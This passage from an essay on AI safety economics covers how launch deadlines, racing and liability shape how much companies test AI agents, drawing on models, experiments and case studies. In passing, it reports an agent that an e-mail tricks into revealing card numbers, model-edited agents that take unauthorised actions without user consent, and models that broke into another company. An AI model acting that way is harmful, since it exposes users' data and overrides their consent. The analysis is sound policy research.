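Suppose each week of delay costs the refund company $50,000, and the company would pay for a quarter of any harm. The first week of final tests would prevent $400,000 of harm, and each later week would prevent 20% less than the one before, because testers find the common problems first. (These figures are invented too.) The company's share of the prevented harm starts at $100,000 a week and drops below $50,000 in the fifth week, so it tests for four weeks. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would test for ten. Four weeks of testing leaves about $820,000 of harm that more testing could have prevented, compared with $215,000 after ten weeks.

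This calculation doesn't depend on the original estimate. A company that planned two weeks of tests and one that planned eight should both stop after four. The estimate matters because companies make commitments based on it. If the refund company's managers are confident about month 15, they may announce the date and end the contracts of the people who handle refunds now. A delay then costs more, say $120,000 a week. That exceeds the $100,000 that the first week of tests would save, so the company skips the final tests. With an accurate forecast, it would have announced a later date and tested for four weeks.

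The choice also depends on what testers have already found. If they discover that an e-mail can make the agent reveal card numbers, a week spent fixing that might prevent $1 million of harm. The company would bear $250,000 of that harm, so it delays the launch even though the delay costs $120,000 a week. If companies follow this rule, they will often postpone a launch to fix a serious fault they know about, but cut short the search for unknown faults.

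A team in a hurry can also fix a fault badly. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team*, a list from 2017, describes how a leading AI developer might discover late that it has to redesign its system. It might find, for example, that it can't add alarms without rewriting much of the code, or that protecting the system from attackers will take many months. According to the list, removing a symptom is usually much easier than fixing its cause, and a team that keeps removing symptoms will eventually silence its alarms without making the system safe. The list is speculative and by its own account narrow, but the refund company could make the same mistake by blocking the exact e-mails that caused leaks in its tests.

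### Racing against other developers

Competition raises D, because customers who would have waited can buy from a rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who delay a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

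If nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε / μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s = μ / (e × n)

With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose full safety. If they stay at maximum enmity but know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

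These teams may not know how capable they are, but each knows exactly how much safety it is getting and how much effort that takes. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety levels only as a possible refinement. A simple version is to suppose that safety takes 1.8 times as much effort as the teams expect, which is the average ratio in the IT data. Two hostile teams that don't know this still put 0.5 into safety, but get only 0.5 / 1.8, or about 0.28. Teams that do know it choose s = μ / (1.8 × e × n), which is also about 0.28. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't change the level of safety in this race, because competition keeps the teams from putting in more than 0.5 either way.

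Better forecasts do help in a milder race. If μ is 2 and e is 0.5, two teams that know the true cost of safety choose full safety. Teams that underestimate the cost think they have reached full safety but have a safety level of only 0.56, which leaves a 44% chance of disaster. These numbers come from a very simple model, but they suggest that better forecasts help most where competition is weak.

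Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that neural networks are hard to interpret, so a company may be overconfident about its system and spend too little on reducing the risk. Customers and regulators know even less about the system than the company does, which weakens the usual pressure on companies to make products safe.

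"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" mainly argues that safety is a collective action problem. Every company might prefer that all of them develop AI carefully, but each gains by cutting its own safety work, and the others then cut theirs to keep up. Cooperation is more likely if the companies trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating themselves, and would all suffer if everyone cheated. An underestimated safety bill makes several of these conditions harder to meet. A company that promises safety work and then finds it costs twice as much loses more by keeping its word, and its rivals have more reason to doubt that it will.

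Askell and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Being first isn't always an advantage, because later companies can learn from the leader's mistakes. Speed also matters in the pharmaceutical industry, but drug companies don't compete by skipping safety tests, most plausibly because regulation and liability make them pay for failures.

Newer models contradict the finding that ignorance is safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The results seem to differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, whereas firms that want to slow down together over a long period must be able to see whether the other is still doing so.

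People playing a simplified race respond to their rivals more than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by one step. An unsafe move advanced them by one and a half steps and earned them more right away, but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

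Players chose unsafe moves about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. But a player's odds of choosing an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after a rival had chosen one. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The players also weren't managers with careers and a company to protect.

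### What companies have done under pressure

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of schedule pressure from a competitor. Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010, and Boeing responded the next year by updating the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The updated plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down automatically. After test flights in 2016, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful but didn't submit a new safety assessment to the FAA. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and most pilots didn't know it existed.

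Boeing also had a financial reason not to draw attention to it. According to the congressional committee that investigated the crashes, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required simulator training. Boeing delivered the first plane in May 2017, slightly earlier than planned. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 then killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, for 20 months in the United States. The crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

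Boeing therefore paid for a large share of the harm, and a few more months of work would have cost it much less. Because its k was high, its mistake was more likely to have been underestimating H. The case also shows why launching on time is poor evidence that safety work went to plan. But this is one extreme case, and investigators also blamed bad design assumptions and weak oversight, so the schedule can't fully explain what happened.

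The evidence about AI companies is thinner. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient methods, including automated tests. The Decoder notes that OpenAI released a revised version of its safety framework shortly after these reports.

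OpenAI's explanation could be right, since a company with enough computers can run 30,000 automated trials in a day. But outside experts still need time to think of new attacks, and engineers need time to fix the flaws those experts find. The length of a test doesn't show how much work went into it, and neither report compared the number of cases or the hours people spent on them. The GPT-4o case fits the rule better, because OpenAI had set the launch date before the tests finished.

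Some safety frameworks include clauses for responding to competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but began rewriting it that August, after the Hugging Face breach (Constantin, 2026).

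Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

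Anthropic's current policy commits it to delaying its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, and that commitment ends when the lead does. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case it must match them. Neither commitment covers a close race with one careless rival. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations but doesn't promise to. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts safety most in a close race, because when everyone's capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a level of safety proportional to its lead.

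These clauses make D part of the policy, and a rival's behaviour can change D suddenly. They don't show that either company has weakened a safeguard because of a rival.

### When software looks for savings

Cost pressure can weaken safety even when developers face no rival or launch date. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, language models repeatedly edited an agent's software to make it cheaper to run. One task required the agent to act only with a user's current consent. The selected program went from safe to unsafe 61 times, and in 60 of those cases the new version was also cheaper. One program's running cost fell by three-quarters, from 1,584 units to 396, but it took 15 unauthorised actions in the hidden tests.

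The 60 out of 61 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the procedure favored cheaper programs, which means that many safe changes would have lowered the cost too. The researchers also warn that the cases aren't independent. Comparing instructions is more informative. When the editors had to cut costs, 48 of 72 programs for the consent task ended up unsafe, compared with 30 of 72 when they had to make the code clearer. A smaller follow-up, which included two models that weren't in that comparison, found no clear difference in final safety between the two instructions.

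Thorough testing prevented the problem and kept most of the savings. Across all four tasks, programs that had to pass the full set of tests from the start ended up safe and were 43% cheaper to run than the originals. Without that requirement, the average saving was 61%, but many of the programs were unsafe. These figures exclude the cost of the tests. When Zhang and colleagues included it, testing cost more than it saved if each version handled only one batch of work, but at 100 batches the total cost was 37% lower than the original program's. A company that frequently replaces its agent therefore has more reason to skip tests than one that keeps the same version for a year.

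### Delays that companies accepted

Developers have also given up sales and time for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Most customers therefore waited about two months for a model of this class.

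OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in probably cost it more. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources from frontier training to safety. Sam Altman said this would have a cost but be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of its planned launch.

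These cases are good evidence against the claim that competition always outweighs safety. They also fit the rule, because each company had found a specific danger before it acted. Anthropic knew that its model could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI's models had already broken into another company. Both companies could keep selling other models during the delay, which made the delay cheaper. None of these cases shows what a company does when its tests are late but haven't found anything serious.

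### Would honest forecasts help?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that planners sometimes benefit from underestimating a project's difficulties, because they also underestimate how inventive they will be in solving them. An accurate forecast of the difficulties alone would therefore stop worthwhile projects. One example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after it opened, the bamboo it depended on flowered and died. The managers found bamboo elsewhere and began looking for faster-growing plants.

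A version of this argument works for a single repair. Suppose the refund company finds a fault that would cause $1 million of harm, of which it would pay $250,000. The repair takes eight weeks at $50,000 a week, or $400,000. If the managers know this, they ship the agent with the fault, but if they expect the repair to take two weeks, they start it. If they learn only after five weeks that three more remain, they finish the work, because those three weeks cost $150,000, less than the company would pay for the harm. Their ignorance has then saved customers far more than the delay cost the company. But if they learn the truth after two weeks, the remaining six cost $300,000, which is more than the company would pay for the harm, so they give up and the first two weeks are wasted.

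Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied to Hirschman in 2016 with data on 2,062 projects, whereas Hirschman had studied 11. In only about 22% of them did unexpectedly high benefits make up for the extra costs, as Hirschman's argument requires. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein concluded that ignorance more often leads planners to start projects they should have rejected. Lavagnon Ika, who studies development projects, called Flyvbjerg's test a straw man, because Hirschman was interested in how people solve problems and not only in costs and benefits. Even so, anyone defending a low forecast has to explain why their project would be among the 22%.

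Safety work can produce the kind of invention Hirschman described. Anthropic, for example, cut the compute overhead of its classifiers from about 24% to roughly 1% within a year. But unlike a paper mill without bamboo, which can't make paper, an AI company can still launch an unsafe product if the invention doesn't arrive in time. Much of the resulting harm may fall on people who had no part in the decision.

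The refund agent shows how a low estimate can lead managers to start a bad project. If the agent is worth $5.6 million, it makes a profit when the safety work costs $1 million but a loss at the IT average of $1.8 million. Managers who forecast the higher cost would cancel the project or choose a simpler design. If they discover it only after spending $4 million on the build, cancelling no longer makes sense, because finishing the safety work for $1.8 million still gets them an agent worth $5.6 million. But they could turn their loss into a profit by skipping some of the safety work.

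A high forecast could persuade managers to pay for limits and tests early, when they cost less, or to leave the market to competitors who expect the work to be easy. The companies that stay would then tend to be the most optimistic, much as the lowest bidder on a contract tends to be the one who underestimated its cost the most. Honest forecasting by one company therefore protects its own customers but may not make the whole market safer.

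### Which remedies change the decision?

A remedy can raise the company's share of the harm, lower the cost of delay, improve its estimate of the harm, or take the decision away from it. The table applies the earlier invented figures to the refund company:

| Situation | Cost of a week's delay | Company's share of harm | Final tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $50,000 | 25% | 4 weeks |
| No remedy, launch date already announced | $120,000 | 25% | none |
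| Full liability | $50,000 | 100% | 10 weeks |
| Full liability, launch date already announced | $120,000 | 100% | 6 weeks |
| Rivals have to meet the same standard | $20,000 | 25% | 8 weeks |

**Liability** raises k, and it works best when victims can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay for it. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can't pay for a large enough catastrophe, so it has too little reason to prevent one. Managers also have to believe the harm could happen. Boeing paid heavily for the MAX crashes, but the threat of having to pay didn't prevent them, and the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment hardly reacted when their own maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%.

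**Common standards** lower D because customers can't switch to a rival that skipped the same tests. The $20,000 in the table is based on the assumption that 60% of the cost of delay came from losing customers this way. OpenAI has proposed common standards that would require frontier developers to show they have adequate safeguards in place at each new threshold of ability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. The proposal doesn't yet define the thresholds.

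The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* argues that it will be difficult for competitors to agree to slow down. Such an agreement could also break antitrust law, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. A government can avoid that problem by setting the standard itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments for measures that change developers' incentives.

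**Independent assessors** mainly improve the estimate of H, because they have less reason than the product team to hope that the remaining risk is small. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions (*An update on independent evaluators*). OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors the following month. If assessors publish bad results, customers may leave, which also raises k. But if assessors can't block a release, the decision stays with the people who pay for the delay. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

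Requiring a regulator's approval takes the release decision away from the company. An underestimate then delays the launch instead of shortening the tests, which gives managers a good reason to forecast honestly. But approval is only as reliable as the regulator's information. The FAA, for example, certified the 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees.

Three proposals before the US Congress combine these remedies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

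- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would do little to lower D.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and so would change the decision most directly.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would therefore change both H and k, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

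The bills are about frontier AI, so they would affect the refund company mainly through its model supplier. The supplier already has some reason to invest in safety, because companies that deploy a model pay for some of its failures and will pay more for a safer one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this relationship and finds that competition among the deploying companies generally increases the supplier's investment in safety. Audits and fines increase that investment further but reduce profits and may slow adoption, while subsidies raise both safety and profits at public expense. Competition still makes developers less careful when they are racing to launch first.
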